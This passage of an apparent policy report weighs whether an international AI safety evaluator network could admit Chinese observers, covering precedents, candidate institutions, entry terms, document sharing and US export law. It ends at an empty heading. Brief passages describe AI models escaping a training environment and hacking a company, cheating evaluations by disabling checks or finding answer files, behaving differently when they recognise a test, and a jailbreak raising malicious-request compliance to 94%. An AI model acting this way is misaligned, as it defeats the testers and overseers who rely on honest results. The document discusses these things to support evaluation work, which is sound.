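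Security concerns have grown since 2013. China called itself a "near-Arctic state" in a policy paper in January 2018 and set out plans for a "Polar Silk Road" of shipping routes. In May 2019, the US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, said in Finland the day before a Council meeting that no such category existed. The Pentagon warned that month that China's civilian research could support a military presence in the Arctic Ocean, possibly including submarines. Chinese and Russian coast guard ships patrolled the Arctic together in October 2024. In July 2025, the US Coast Guard sent an aircraft to monitor a Chinese research icebreaker over seabed that the United States claims north of Alaska.

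None of this happened in the Council's meetings, and China remains an observer. The ministers can suspend an observer whose activities conflict with the Council's founding declaration, but they have apparently never suspended China. Observer status did not restrain China's activities elsewhere in the region, and there is little public evidence that it made them easier.

The Pentagon's concern about dual-use research would also apply to AI evaluation, and probably more directly. Chinese scientists can map the seabed without the Council's help, but a Chinese evaluator might learn a useful elicitation technique at a meeting.

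### The steel forum that China left

The Global Forum on Steel Excess Capacity also came out of the Hangzhou summit. It started work in December 2016 with 33 members, including China, and the OECD supported it. Members exchanged data on their steel capacity and the government support behind it, including subsidies, and reviewed one another's policies.

The forum's initial term was three years. When ministers met in Tokyo in October 2019, most members wanted to extend it, but China refused. Chinese officials said that the forum had done its job and that China had cut more than 150 million tonnes of capacity. The other members continued the forum without China.

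In February 2016, ten months before the forum started, China's government set a target of cutting 100 to 150 million tonnes of steel capacity, so the forum deserves little credit for the mills China closed. As a member, China had to answer questions about its subsidies, and it had little to gain from staying once it could say it had met its target. It has no comparable duty at the OECD Steel Committee, where it is only an invitee.

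### Why China moved up in one body and not the others

Three factors might explain why China went from observer to member at FATF but not elsewhere: a material reward for joining, a clear list of entry requirements, and low security stakes. The ratings in this table are rough judgements.

| Body | Reward for full membership | Entry conditions | Security stakes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FATF | High, for banks expanding abroad | Clear and within China's power | Moderate | Observer in 2005, member in 2007 |
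| IEA | Moderate | Clear, but include OECD membership | High in an oil emergency | Association since 2015 |
| WTO procurement agreement | High, but costly at home | Open to bargaining | Moderate | Observer since 2002 |
| Paris Club | Low for so large a lender | Fairly clear | Low | Occasional participant |
| Arctic Council | Membership not available | Clear for observers | Low in meetings, high in the region | Observer since 2013 |
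| Steel forum | Low | G20 countries could join | Low | Member in 2016, left in 2019 |

Six selected cases cannot establish a cause. The conditions also overlap, and timing may matter more than any of them. FATF admitted China in 2007, when Western governments were keen to bring it into international institutions. If China had applied in 2020 with the same laws, FATF might have decided differently.

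A material reward seems to matter most in whether China joins, provided it outweighs what China must give up. FATF membership helped Chinese banks, and the government could pass the necessary law without giving up much control. The procurement agreement also offered a large reward, but China would have had to open contracts it preferred to reserve for its own companies. At the Paris Club and the steel forum, membership would mainly have exposed China to questions about its loans and subsidies. China's entry into the ICH, which promised faster access to new medicines, fits this pattern.

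Clear conditions probably helped at FATF, because Chinese officials who wanted a new law could point to a specific benefit from passing it. They were not enough at the IEA, where China cannot meet one of the criteria without joining a different organisation. In the procurement talks the conditions were unclear, so China could keep improving its offer without knowing what would be enough.

Security concerns seem to have affected what a seat covered more than whether China held one. China did not join the Paris Club or stay in the steel forum, though security stakes were low in both, while FATF admitted it despite working on terrorist financing and sanctions. The IEA reserved emergency decisions for its members, and the Arctic states excluded military matters from the Arctic Council's work.

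The evaluator network could fairly easily set clear entry conditions, such as asking a candidate to follow its published guidance on testing. Offering a reward for meeting them would be harder, because members do not yet recognise one another's test results. Without a reward, China might treat an observer seat as it has treated the procurement agreement and the Paris Club, attending when the subject interests it and changing little at home.

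## Who could admit Chinese evaluators, whom they would admit, and how status ends

If the Network's members decided to create a limited status for China, they could start from the November 2024 proposal by Adan and colleagues, which set out three grades and discussed where China might fit. No later public proposal for the Network seems to go into as much detail.

### The 2024 proposal

| | Core member | Associate | Observer |
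|---|---|---|---|
| Meant for | Countries with an established evaluator | Countries whose government work on AI safety is at an early stage | Other countries, international organisations, universities and companies with relevant expertise |
| Part in decisions | Full vote | May follow some decisions, without a vote | None |
| Working groups | May lead them | May join them | May join particular groups or projects |
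| Shared resources | All | Selected | Selected |
| Duties | Take part in all activities and help run the Network, for example by hosting meetings | Contribute to working groups and share information | Give expert advice |

The associate grade is mainly for beginners, and China is not one. But Adan and colleagues thought it could also suit a country that does serious safety work if core members hesitate to work closely with it for geopolitical reasons or because its cybersecurity is weak.

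They gave two options for China. The Chinese government could become an associate, and core members would then cooperate with it where interests overlap without having to take up subjects such as human rights. Alternatively, the Network could admit particular Chinese institutions or scientists as observers and leave the government out.

Letting the Network choose which Chinese institutions to admit made more sense in 2024, before CnAISDA existed. IAPS, the think tank that published the 2024 proposal, also published the survey *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, which now carries a note calling CnAISDA China's official counterpart. If the Network passed over CnAISDA and invited a laboratory instead, Beijing could take offence and tell the laboratory to decline.

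More recent proposals for working with China mostly don't involve giving it a seat. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) write that several people at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July told Graylin, without prompting, that they would support an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Graylin proposed that the United States and China agree on a shared vocabulary for AI incidents and a set of tests that both recognise. The two governments could do this without asking the other nine members of the Network.

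### Who would decide

Without a voting rule, the members would first have to agree on how to admit an observer. A member that wants to keep China out could therefore block its admission by refusing to agree to a procedure, without a formal veto or a vote against a candidate.

Some members could also hurt the Network by withdrawing if they were overruled, since all its work is voluntary. The American evaluator, CAISI, would be especially hard to replace because most of the leading AI companies are in the United States. Adan and colleagues thought companies shared information with the American and British governments largely because the companies were located in those countries. The other members would be unlikely to risk losing CAISI to admit a Chinese observer. An objection from Kenya would carry less weight, even though Kenya is formally an equal member.

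A guest invitation is easier because in practice the host decides, as Britain did at Bletchley and the United States did in San Francisco. As Network Coordinator, Britain could perhaps invite a Chinese evaluator to one session, but it could not create a lasting status this way. Members who disliked the invitation would have to decide whether to attend.

Adan and colleagues also proposed working groups that last for a single project, partly to try out newcomers. If the cooperation went badly, the difficulty would end with the project. The other members would still have to at least tolerate the arrangement, but it is easier to get them to tolerate six months of work on one subject than a permanent seat.

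### Where the members stand

The United States is the member most likely to object, but its position is mixed. On 10 November 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Washington expected to exchange best practices with China "for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Comparing such practices is the Network's main work. Ten days later Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

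The two statements are compatible if Washington wants to discuss testing with Beijing directly and on its own terms. Trump's remarks at the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November are consistent with this reading. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi Jinping asked for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

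The Treasury leads the talks with China, but CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Bessent had earlier spoken of differences between the two departments over chips, then played them down. Even if the Treasury favoured a Chinese observer, it would have to persuade the Commerce Department, whose public position is tougher.

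CAISI's published work on China has been adversarial. In September 2025 it compared DeepSeek's models with American ones and found them weaker and less secure. The most secure DeepSeek model it tested complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI could run these tests without Chinese help because DeepSeek publishes its weights. The United States therefore doesn't need a Chinese partner to learn how Chinese models behave, though it might need one to learn how China tests them.

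The other members have said much less. Britain does not appear to have stated a position on a Chinese seat in the Network, but it invited China to Bletchley, which suggests it is more open to one than the United States is. Singapore already works with BAAI on testing. There is little public evidence of what the remaining members think, and if the United States refused, they would not have to decide whether to admit China.

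A change in Washington could therefore matter more than canvassing the other nine. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University argued before the September summit that Trump and Xi only had to "create political space" by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries, and did not need a formal agreement.

### Which Chinese body could take the seat

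An ideal representative would be able to speak for the Chinese state, know how to test models and prompt no security objections. No candidate meets all three conditions. The ratings below are rough judgements based on public information.

| Candidate | Authority to speak for the state | Skill in testing | Likely security objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CnAISDA | Highest, since it represents China abroad | Depends on its member institutions | Its members include BAAI and a centre that does some military work |
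| CAICT | Considerable, as part of the industry ministry | Good; runs regular evaluations | The ministry also oversees defence industry |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Limited, though the government backs it | Probably the best | Develops its own models |
| Institute for AI International Governance, Tsinghua | Limited, though its leaders have influence | Little; it studies policy | Other parts of Tsinghua do defence research |
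| BAAI | Limited, though the government backs it | Some | On the US Entity List; develops its own models |
| Individual scientists | None | Varies | Depends on the employer |

CAICT's tests overlap only partly with the Network's. IAPS found that CAICT's Fangsheng platform checks for gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality". One benchmark apparently tests whether a model appeals for rights. The Shanghai laboratory's SALAD-Bench is closer to what Western evaluators do, because it covers help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The laboratory also built OpenCompass, a widely used evaluation platform.

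The Shanghai laboratory's main purpose is to support the Chinese AI industry and make technical breakthroughs. If its staff learned a better elicitation technique at a Network meeting, colleagues there could use it to improve a model. CAICT poses a milder version of this problem because it helps lead an alliance of Chinese AI companies. Adan and colleagues suggested admitting companies as observers only if they kept the voluntary safety commitments made at the Seoul summit and the White House. Members could apply a similar test to any Chinese institution that develops models.

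Another possible partner is TC260, a committee of China's national standards body. IAPS thought it the most promising contact on standards. Because the committee covers so many subjects, IAPS advised engaging individuals who had worked on AI safety. TC260 could help if members wanted Chinese testers to adopt the Network's guidance. But its standard for testing generative AI also covers political control of what models write, which several members would not want to endorse.

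Individual scientists would be the easiest to invite. Adan and colleagues named Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Ya-Qin Zhang and Qiqi Gao, who all co-wrote a well-known paper on extreme AI risks. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American institute that campaigns on the dangers of AI, adds Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and lists Zeng, Yao and Xue among CnAISDA's leaders. A scientist attending in a personal capacity can explain Chinese thinking but can't promise that a laboratory will share its results. The contact also ends if the scientist retires or falls out of favour.

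The best arrangement is probably to give the seat to CnAISDA and have the Network approve its delegates by name and institution. CnAISDA could then send testers from Shanghai and CAICT, and members could turn down a delegate from BAAI without rejecting the whole association. China might dislike the screening, but it has accepted a somewhat similar arrangement at the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, which deals with three named Chinese bodies.

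### The US-China dialogue and the incident channel

China already talks with the United States about AI as an equal, so it might find observer or associate status in the Network unattractive. The two governments held a first round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, according to CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026). That November, their presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to hold AI talks between their governments.

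The first session under the new arrangement took place in September during trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two sides formally agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits. They scheduled the next round for November and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported.

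The governments have published very little about how the channel will work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Bessent had proposed a system for incidents that could threaten national security. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, said in early October that, as far as he knew, the channel was already running.

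A US-China channel for AI safety alerts is only useful if someone answers. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, recalled that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the channel required only an acknowledgement of shared vulnerabilities, not strategic trust. Sun suggested named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures.

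It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 8 October China's foreign ministry would not say when the dialogue would meet or whether senior officials would attend, and referred the question to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. Bessent expected the Shenzhen summit to advance the dialogue. The summit produced an understanding that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, but Bessent's later account of the summit did not mention a separate round. On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as set for that month.

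As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the round took place or was cancelled. Officials may have met quietly, or the two sides may have treated the summit as enough. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Disputes over chips and export controls remain, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

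The dialogue could help or hurt the case for a Chinese seat in the Network. If the two governments exchange testing practices, other members will find it harder to argue that discussing them with China is too dangerous. But American officials might say that the dialogue makes a seat unnecessary. The other nine members would then depend on those officials to tell them what China had said.

### Would Beijing accept a lesser seat?

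In September 2026 the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated that the United Nations should play the central role in governing AI, and added that China was willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). China's support for the UN evidently does not stop it from joining other talks.

Beijing is more hostile to small groups that leave it out. When a reporter asked on 16 November about a declaration on AI that the United States had reportedly signed with nine other countries, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that countries should not draw ideological lines in AI or form closed and exclusive "small circles" (Yicai, *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子*, 2026). Mao was not talking about the Network, but Beijing could easily describe it in the same words. An observer seat might soften that complaint, but it might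 also make China look like a supporter of a club it can't influence.

China now also has its own organisation. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2026. WAICO is based in Shanghai, and its reported founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Serbia but no major Western democracy. It aims mainly to help developing countries with training, data and computing power. At the conference that followed the signing, Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years.

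WAICO does little that resembles comparing test methods, so it is not a direct substitute for the Network. Graylin and colleagues reported one reading in which China is building a rival institution to set standards before the UN can, and another in which WAICO's programme closely matches a fund the UN has proposed and could work alongside it. Graylin thought the first reading was right about China's motives and the second about what WAICO does, and recommended that Western countries consider observer status in WAICO.

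That suggests an exchange in which a few members of the Network observe WAICO while CnAISDA observes the Network. China could present this at home as reciprocity between two organisations, which is easier to defend than a junior place in a Western-led club. The drawback for the members is that they would give WAICO some of the legitimacy it lacks.

Beijing might also ask for something more tangible. The request Graylin heard most often in Shanghai was for the United States to take Chinese companies off its sanctions and export control lists. The Network can't grant that and can offer little besides information and contacts. China's behaviour at the OECD suggests it may leave such an offer unanswered for years.

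Taiwan's name is a smaller obstacle, but it could delay agreement on a text. Beijing would probably want assurances about the name Taiwan would use if it joined the Network later. Members could avoid the question by listing evaluators under their institutional names, or they could use the ICH's name for Taiwan. As long as China had no part in decisions, it could object to a Taiwanese evaluator but not block one.

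### The case for a seat and the case against

Supporters of contact argue that it shows Washington what China is doing. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, defended talks on these grounds in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). She said that cutting off contact would leave the US unable to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. This argument may persuade American officials, but Chinese officials can read it too, and China's delegates will be guarded if members defend its seat as a source of intelligence.

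Shared danger is a stronger argument because it gives both sides a reason to be candid. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists incidents in the summer of 2026 in which AI models acted outside the limits of their tests. OpenAI models broke out of a training environment and hacked another company. Models from Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot also went beyond what their testers intended. Evaluators on both sides therefore have to work out how to test a capable model without letting it escape, and they could learn from a tester in Shanghai who solves part of that problem.

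Chinese models are also spreading outside China, including among American companies. If evaluators in the Network and in China used similar methods, a foreign buyer could better understand a Chinese safety report.

The Network's members have specific reasons to distrust China. On 8 September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, which means training their own models on the output of American ones. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this, and China called the accusation groundless. If the agencies are right, a Chinese delegate could hardly promise that nothing heard in a meeting would reach those companies.

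The two sides may also mean different things by safety. Contacts close to China's regulators told Graylin that safety in practice meant security and control of information, and that Chinese AI companies mostly treated it as compliance. But in a July speech in Shanghai, quoted by MIRI, Xi called for constant work "to forestall loss of control" over AI. Graylin advised starting with criminals and terrorists who might use AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks, since both governments want to stop them. Members could keep political content off the agenda in the same way, though a Chinese observer might ask why the agenda included American views on bias but not Chinese views on public order.

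How much a Chinese observer would harm the Network depends mostly on whether the ten members would speak less freely with one present. They probably already hold back a good deal. Adan and colleagues thought that methods for testing national security risks might be best shared only among evaluators whose countries already exchange intelligence, which would leave out some current members. If members share those methods bilaterally, a Chinese observer at the Network's more general meetings would do little harm. On balance, a limited observer seat seems worth offering, provided members can withdraw it without causing a crisis.

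### Terms of entry, review and removal

Members would find it easier to admit China if they agreed in advance how its status could end. They could put the terms in a short letter that both sides sign.

1. **Entry.** The Chinese government confirms in writing that CnAISDA speaks for it on testing. CnAISDA names its delegates and their employers, declares any military work those employers do, and accepts the Network's confidentiality rules. It also publishes one evaluation of a Chinese model that follows the Network's guidance, so that members can judge its methods.
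2. **Duration and review.** The status lasts two years. Before it expires, members check whether the delegates attended, contributed and kept to the rules.
3. **Suspension.** The coordinator can pause access for up to 90 days if several members ask for it, and must give CnAISDA the reasons.
4. **Removal.** Members can end the status after the pause, or at any time with six months' notice. CnAISDA can leave on the same notice. Its duty to protect what it learned continues afterwards, as it does in MDEP.

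The entry test is based partly on the ICH's and is within China's power to meet. The 90-day and six-month figures are only illustrations.

In a body that works by consensus, the default at the end of the two years determines whether a single member can preserve the status or end it. One friendly member can preserve a status that continues until everyone agrees to end it, while one hostile member can end a status that lapses unless everyone agrees to renew it. The United States would presumably insist that the status lapse, and China would see that as making its seat depend on Washington's approval. A compromise would be to renew the status automatically unless three members object.

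Some suspensions will be unrelated to the observer's conduct in the Network, as with Belarus at the OECD and WENRA. A crisis over Taiwan could lead to China's suspension whatever the terms of the letter. A written procedure for reinstatement would still help, such as a decision every six months on whether to lift the suspension, because WENRA has published no date or condition for the return of Russia and Belarus.

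Suppose in the tenth month the United States accuses the Shanghai laboratory of using a technique from a Network meeting to train a model. Under these terms, the coordinator could pause the laboratory's participation while CAICT's delegates continued to attend. The members would have 90 days to investigate. But the evidence might come from American intelligence that Washington would not show to the other members, and China would certainly ask to see it. The members would need to agree beforehand whether to act on an accusation they could not check.

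## Meetings and documents: what a Chinese observer could see

A letter like this would settle how long China kept its status. Members would probably worry more about what Chinese delegates heard and read in the meantime.

The Network's meeting in Seoul in July 2026 gives some idea of what a Chinese observer could see. According to UK AISI, members demonstrated evaluation tools, discussed problems they had in testing AI agents, and mapped out current and future best practice. Industry leaders and civil society groups also attended. The members do not appear to have published an agenda, so it is unclear which sessions these outsiders joined.

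### Sorting the sessions by grade

The table applies the OECD's three grades to the Seoul meeting. The last row uses an example from the San Diego meeting, because the public account of the Seoul meeting includes no decision about how the Network is run.

| Session | Invitee | Participant | Associate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations of evaluation tools | Attends if invited; speaks if the chair allows | Attends, asks questions, can propose a demonstration | Same as a participant |
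| Problems in testing AI agents | Attends the open part if invited | Attends the open part; can propose a problem to discuss | Attends all of it, unless the invitation excludes the subject |
| Mapping best practice | Listens if invited; speaks if the chair allows | Can propose subjects for future guidance | Also helps choose the subjects |
| Agreeing the text of guidance | May hear an open discussion | May comment in an open discussion | Takes part in the decision |
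| Name and coordinator (San Diego) | Probably kept out | Probably kept out | Takes part, unless the invitation excludes it |

A delegate can learn a lot just by attending, especially when members discuss tests that went wrong. If the delegate may also speak, they can ask why the tests went wrong, and members can hear how Chinese testers approach the same problem.

Participants can influence what the Network works on by proposing agenda items. In San Diego the members agreed on eight points about good evaluation. One, according to UK AISI, was that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, since safeguards may work differently from place to place. A Chinese evaluator could contribute to this. As a participant it could propose a session on Chinese-language testing, while as an invitee it would have to wait for a member to suggest one. But a participant could also propose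 a session on content that threatens "public order", and the members would then have to reject a proposal from a delegation they had chosen to admit.

Members could also invite China to work on only one text. The OECD allows this for talks on a legal instrument, with the same kind of 15-day notice that committees use to add an invitee. Members could do the same for the Network's next guidance, on testing agents.

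Some events require no observer or associate status. On 8 December 2025, a few days after the San Diego meeting, UK AISI co-hosted a full-day workshop there, Evaluating Evaluations' *Evaluating AI in Practice* (2025). People registered on a public web page, and 121 attended. A tester from Shanghai with an American visa could presumably have attended too.

### Objections to having China in the room

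Evaluators learn a lot from one another's failures. If a tester admits that a model got a high score by finding an answer file left in the test environment, the other members can check their own tests for the same mistake. But a rival would also learn that this evaluator's scores had been unreliable, and perhaps which model it had overrated. With a Chinese delegate present, the tester might wait and tell the other members in a private call.

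Companies and campaigners attended at least part of the Seoul meeting, but some members would certainly say less in front of a rival government. This seems the most serious objection, because it would be hard for the other members to notice what was being left out.

Questions can also reveal priorities. If American testers keep asking how to detect a model that hides its knowledge of biology, a listener may guess that they have seen one do it. Delegates could save such questions for members-only sessions. Chinese delegates' questions could likewise reveal priorities that members now have to infer from published papers.

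Personal contacts are harder to control. An intelligence service could use a series of meetings to learn who works on which tests and who might answer a friendly email. The Network meets alongside large AI research conferences, where members' staff can already meet Chinese researchers, so excluding China from the meeting gives only limited protection. But a standing seat would bring the same people together repeatedly, making relationships easier to build. Members could brief their staff and require them to report unusual approaches, as governments commonly do.

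The obvious way to protect the discussions is to split the agenda. In Seoul, observers could have attended an open day on tool demonstrations, best practice and the general difficulties of testing agents. Members could have met alone the next day to discuss particular models. This would protect specific findings fairly well, as long as delegates did not share the closed discussions with observers outside the meeting.

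One drawback of splitting the agenda is that it gives members a reason to move anything interesting to the closed day. China may then conclude that the open day is a show put on for its benefit. Members could limit this by requiring the chair to give a short reason for closing each item, so that Chinese delegates would at least know what kind of subject they were missing.

### Which documents would come with the seat

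Countries negotiating to join the OECD receive the documents for the discussions they are allowed to attend. If the Network adopted the same rule, its chair would mostly determine who gets which documents by deciding which sessions to open. The table is a rough judgement of what this rule would mean for an invitee or participant.

| Document | What the status would normally open | Harm if a rival obtained it |
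|---|---|---|
| Published texts | Everything | None beyond what publication already allows |
| Drafts of guidance | Drafts for the sessions the observer attends | Low; they show where members disagree |
| Institutional know-how | Most of it | Low, unless it reveals gaps in staff or skills |
| Test software | Open-source tools; others case by case | Low for general tools, higher for unpublished test questions |
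| Results on released models | Scores and a description of the method | Low for scores, higher for ways around safeguards |
| Results on unreleased models | Nothing | High; they reveal what a company can do and when it may release it |
| Findings on weapons or cyber capability | A public summary, if there is one | Potentially very high |

An associate could see everything in the table, including the last two rows, unless its invitation excluded them, so forgetting an exclusion would be more dangerous with an associate than with a participant.

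Adan and colleagues list several of these categories as information that evaluators can share at very low risk. Their examples include how a country set up its evaluator, which models to test and for what, the software for running tests, and what counts as an AI incident. Sharing what counts as an incident would also help the US-China incident channel, since the two governments have to agree on which events to report.

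Results are harder to classify because one test produces several documents that differ in sensitivity. Suppose an evaluator asks a released model 100 questions about dangerous biology. The score, perhaps 83% with a confidence interval from 74% to 89%, and a general description of the method are usually safe to share, but the questions may not be. The full logs contain every answer the model gave, including any dangerous ones. If the evaluator had to get past the model's safeguards, the logs also show how the evaluator did it.

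Members could therefore give an observer the first two documents and withhold the rest. In another of the San Diego points, the members agreed that evaluators should describe each evaluation separately in their reports, so an observer could receive the chapter on mathematics without the chapter on cyberattacks.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED) in a series by Network members, starts from a preference for openness but distinguishes between the public, trusted actors and the model's developer. It suggests that evaluators could send jailbreak methods securely to trustworthy parties, such as the developer or "government institutions like the members of" the Network. An observer is not a member, so China would not automatically receive such material under this approach. If members treated China as a trusted actor merely because it had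 a seat, they would undo the distinction between trusted actors and everyone else.

For dangerous question sets, an evaluator could follow the Canadian approach. Instead of sharing the questions, it would explain how it built and checked the set, and add some general data and possibly a few invented examples. An observer could then judge whether the test was sensible without seeing a question that would help someone make a weapon.

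Harmless test questions can need protection too, because if a developer trains a model on them, the model's score no longer shows how it would handle new ones. ISED advises evaluators to hold back part of each test set, and warns that this substantially reduces the risk only if the part is large. The Shanghai laboratory and BAAI both develop models, so members would have good reason to withhold unpublished questions from them. The same applies to the American companies that attend Network events.

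### How much is public already

The Network's members publish much of their general method, so an observer would gain less from its papers than the secrecy around AI testing might suggest. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which the Network completed in July, is guidance meant to help outside testers who work for businesses and governments "in the Network and outside of it". It includes practical advice on elicitation, the subject evaluators are supposedly most reluctant to discuss.

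The members advise testers to divide their questions into three separate sets:

- two to five questions for trying things out by hand
- typically 70% to 80% of the questions for improving prompts and settings
- the remaining 20% to 30% for the final test, which testers should not look at until they have finished tuning

The members call failure to keep the sets apart one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

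The guidance also explains how models can cheat by searching for answers online, disabling a check they are failing or finding a solution left in the test environment. The members recommend cutting off internet access where the test does not need it and using another AI model to scan the logs for cheating. They also warn that a model may recognise a test and behave differently without mentioning it. They tell testers to record whether safeguards were switched on and what methods they used to get around them.

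However, the guidance covers only existing tests that software can score automatically, not the most sensitive work. It leaves out how to design a test, interpret the results, attack a model's safeguards, test agents and measure whether a model helps a person do something harmful, though it refers readers to other published work on some of these subjects. A Chinese tester could learn from it how to run a sound question-and-answer test, but not which prompts the British or American evaluator used to get a particular model to help with an attack.

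Drafts are sometimes public as well. The guidance builds on an American text, and by February 2026 NIST had released CAISI's draft on the subject for public comment. A Chinese tester could therefore read and comment on the American draft without any status in the Network.

The Network also publishes some joint results. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) notes that members published the results of that exercise, which covered AI agents and included a section on cybersecurity. Members evidently think they can say something useful in public about a sensitive subject.

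An observer seat would mostly give China earlier access to texts it could read anyway, and a chance to ask members why they made particular choices. This makes the seat less dangerous than opponents might fear, but also less attractive to Beijing.

### What American export law allows

American law would limit what CAISI and American companies could give a Chinese observer, whatever the Network's own rules allowed. The Export Administration Regulations cover technical information as well as goods. If an American explains a controlled technology to a Chinese delegate, the law treats this as an export to China, even if they are in San Diego. The regulations also apply to American technology abroad, so a British evaluator could need an American licence to pass it on.

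The main exception is for published information. With few exclusions, the regulations do not apply to information anyone can obtain freely, for example from a public website or at an open conference, so the Network's guidance and open-source test software are safe to share. The exception can also cover a draft that authors send to co-authors or reviewers with the aim of publishing it. Similarly, Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of model weights once they publish them, so export controls can work only at other points.

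Controls on unpublished information depend on its content. General knowledge about testing probably falls into the lowest category of control, which Americans can usually send to China without a licence. Much stricter rules apply to information that helps someone make chemical or biological weapons and to some information about hacking tools. Evaluators would want to withhold most of that material anyway.

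Export restrictions also depend on who the recipient is. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, keeps an Entity List of organisations that it says have acted against American national security or foreign policy interests, or pose "a significant risk" of doing so. Americans generally need a licence to send a listed Chinese organisation even low-level technology. BAAI is the only institution in CnAISDA known to be on the list, but the bureau adds names often, so members would have to check the list before each meeting.

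BAAI's listing could limit document sharing even if no one from BAAI attended. An American could break the rules by emailing an unpublished paper to CnAISDA, knowing that it would forward a copy to BAAI. To prevent this, the members would need a list of named recipients, and CnAISDA would have to agree not to circulate the papers among its own institutions.

In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations, but it suspended the change that November after a trade truce with China. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the suspension in place until 10 January 2027. Even if the suspension ended, the rule would probably not cover CnAISDA, which is a coalition with no known owner. The rule might cover any company that BAAI controlled.

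There is also an exception for writing standards. American companies had been unsure whether they could discuss even low-level technology in standards meetings that listed Chinese companies attended. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security allowed them to do so without a licence if the group intended to publish the resulting standard, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm. The bureau revised the scope of the exception in *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations* (2024). According to its *Department of Commerce Announces Major Update to U.S. Leadership* (2024), the aim was to let American companies take an active part in standards work without transferring technology that harms national security.

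This exception still appears to be in force, and it might cover a session on the Network's next guidance even if someone from BAAI took part. Government lawyers would have to decide whether the work qualifies, because the Network writes best practice and is not a formal standards body. The exception would not cover technology under tighter controls, or test results, which members do not exchange in order to write a standard.

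Politics might stop American officials from using the exception even if the lawyers approved. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, quoted by Miller & Chevalier (2026), calls for exporting American AI, including its standards, to countries "willing to join America's AI alliance". Officials who see standards as an American export to allies may not want China to help write them.

The newest rules, from the week of the Shenzhen summit, mostly concern chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also formally cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The government had never enforced that rule. Cancelling it appears to leave no general control written specifically for model weights, but other restrictions can still apply to particular recipients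 and uses.

The November rule probably does not prevent a Chinese evaluator from questioning an American model over the internet. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley explains that the agency has historically not treated remote use of software on an American server as an export, as long as the user cannot download the software and receives no code or controlled technology. The new rule narrows that position for data centres that supply Chinese companies with more computing power than roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide, which is far more than an ordinary test would use.

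The rule shows how little trust there is, even within the Network. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, a member, because the agency sees a higher-than-normal risk that they will end up elsewhere. Wiley also reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the agency to act. The Treasury, which leads the AI talks with China, is evidently not a reliable advocate of openness.

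American export law would therefore allow a Chinese observer to receive most of what the Network is likely to offer. It would make BAAI's presence awkward and require care with unpublished papers. CAISI and the export control agency are both part of the Commerce Department, which could settle many of the remaining doubts itself if it wanted China to take part.

### Why companies might share less

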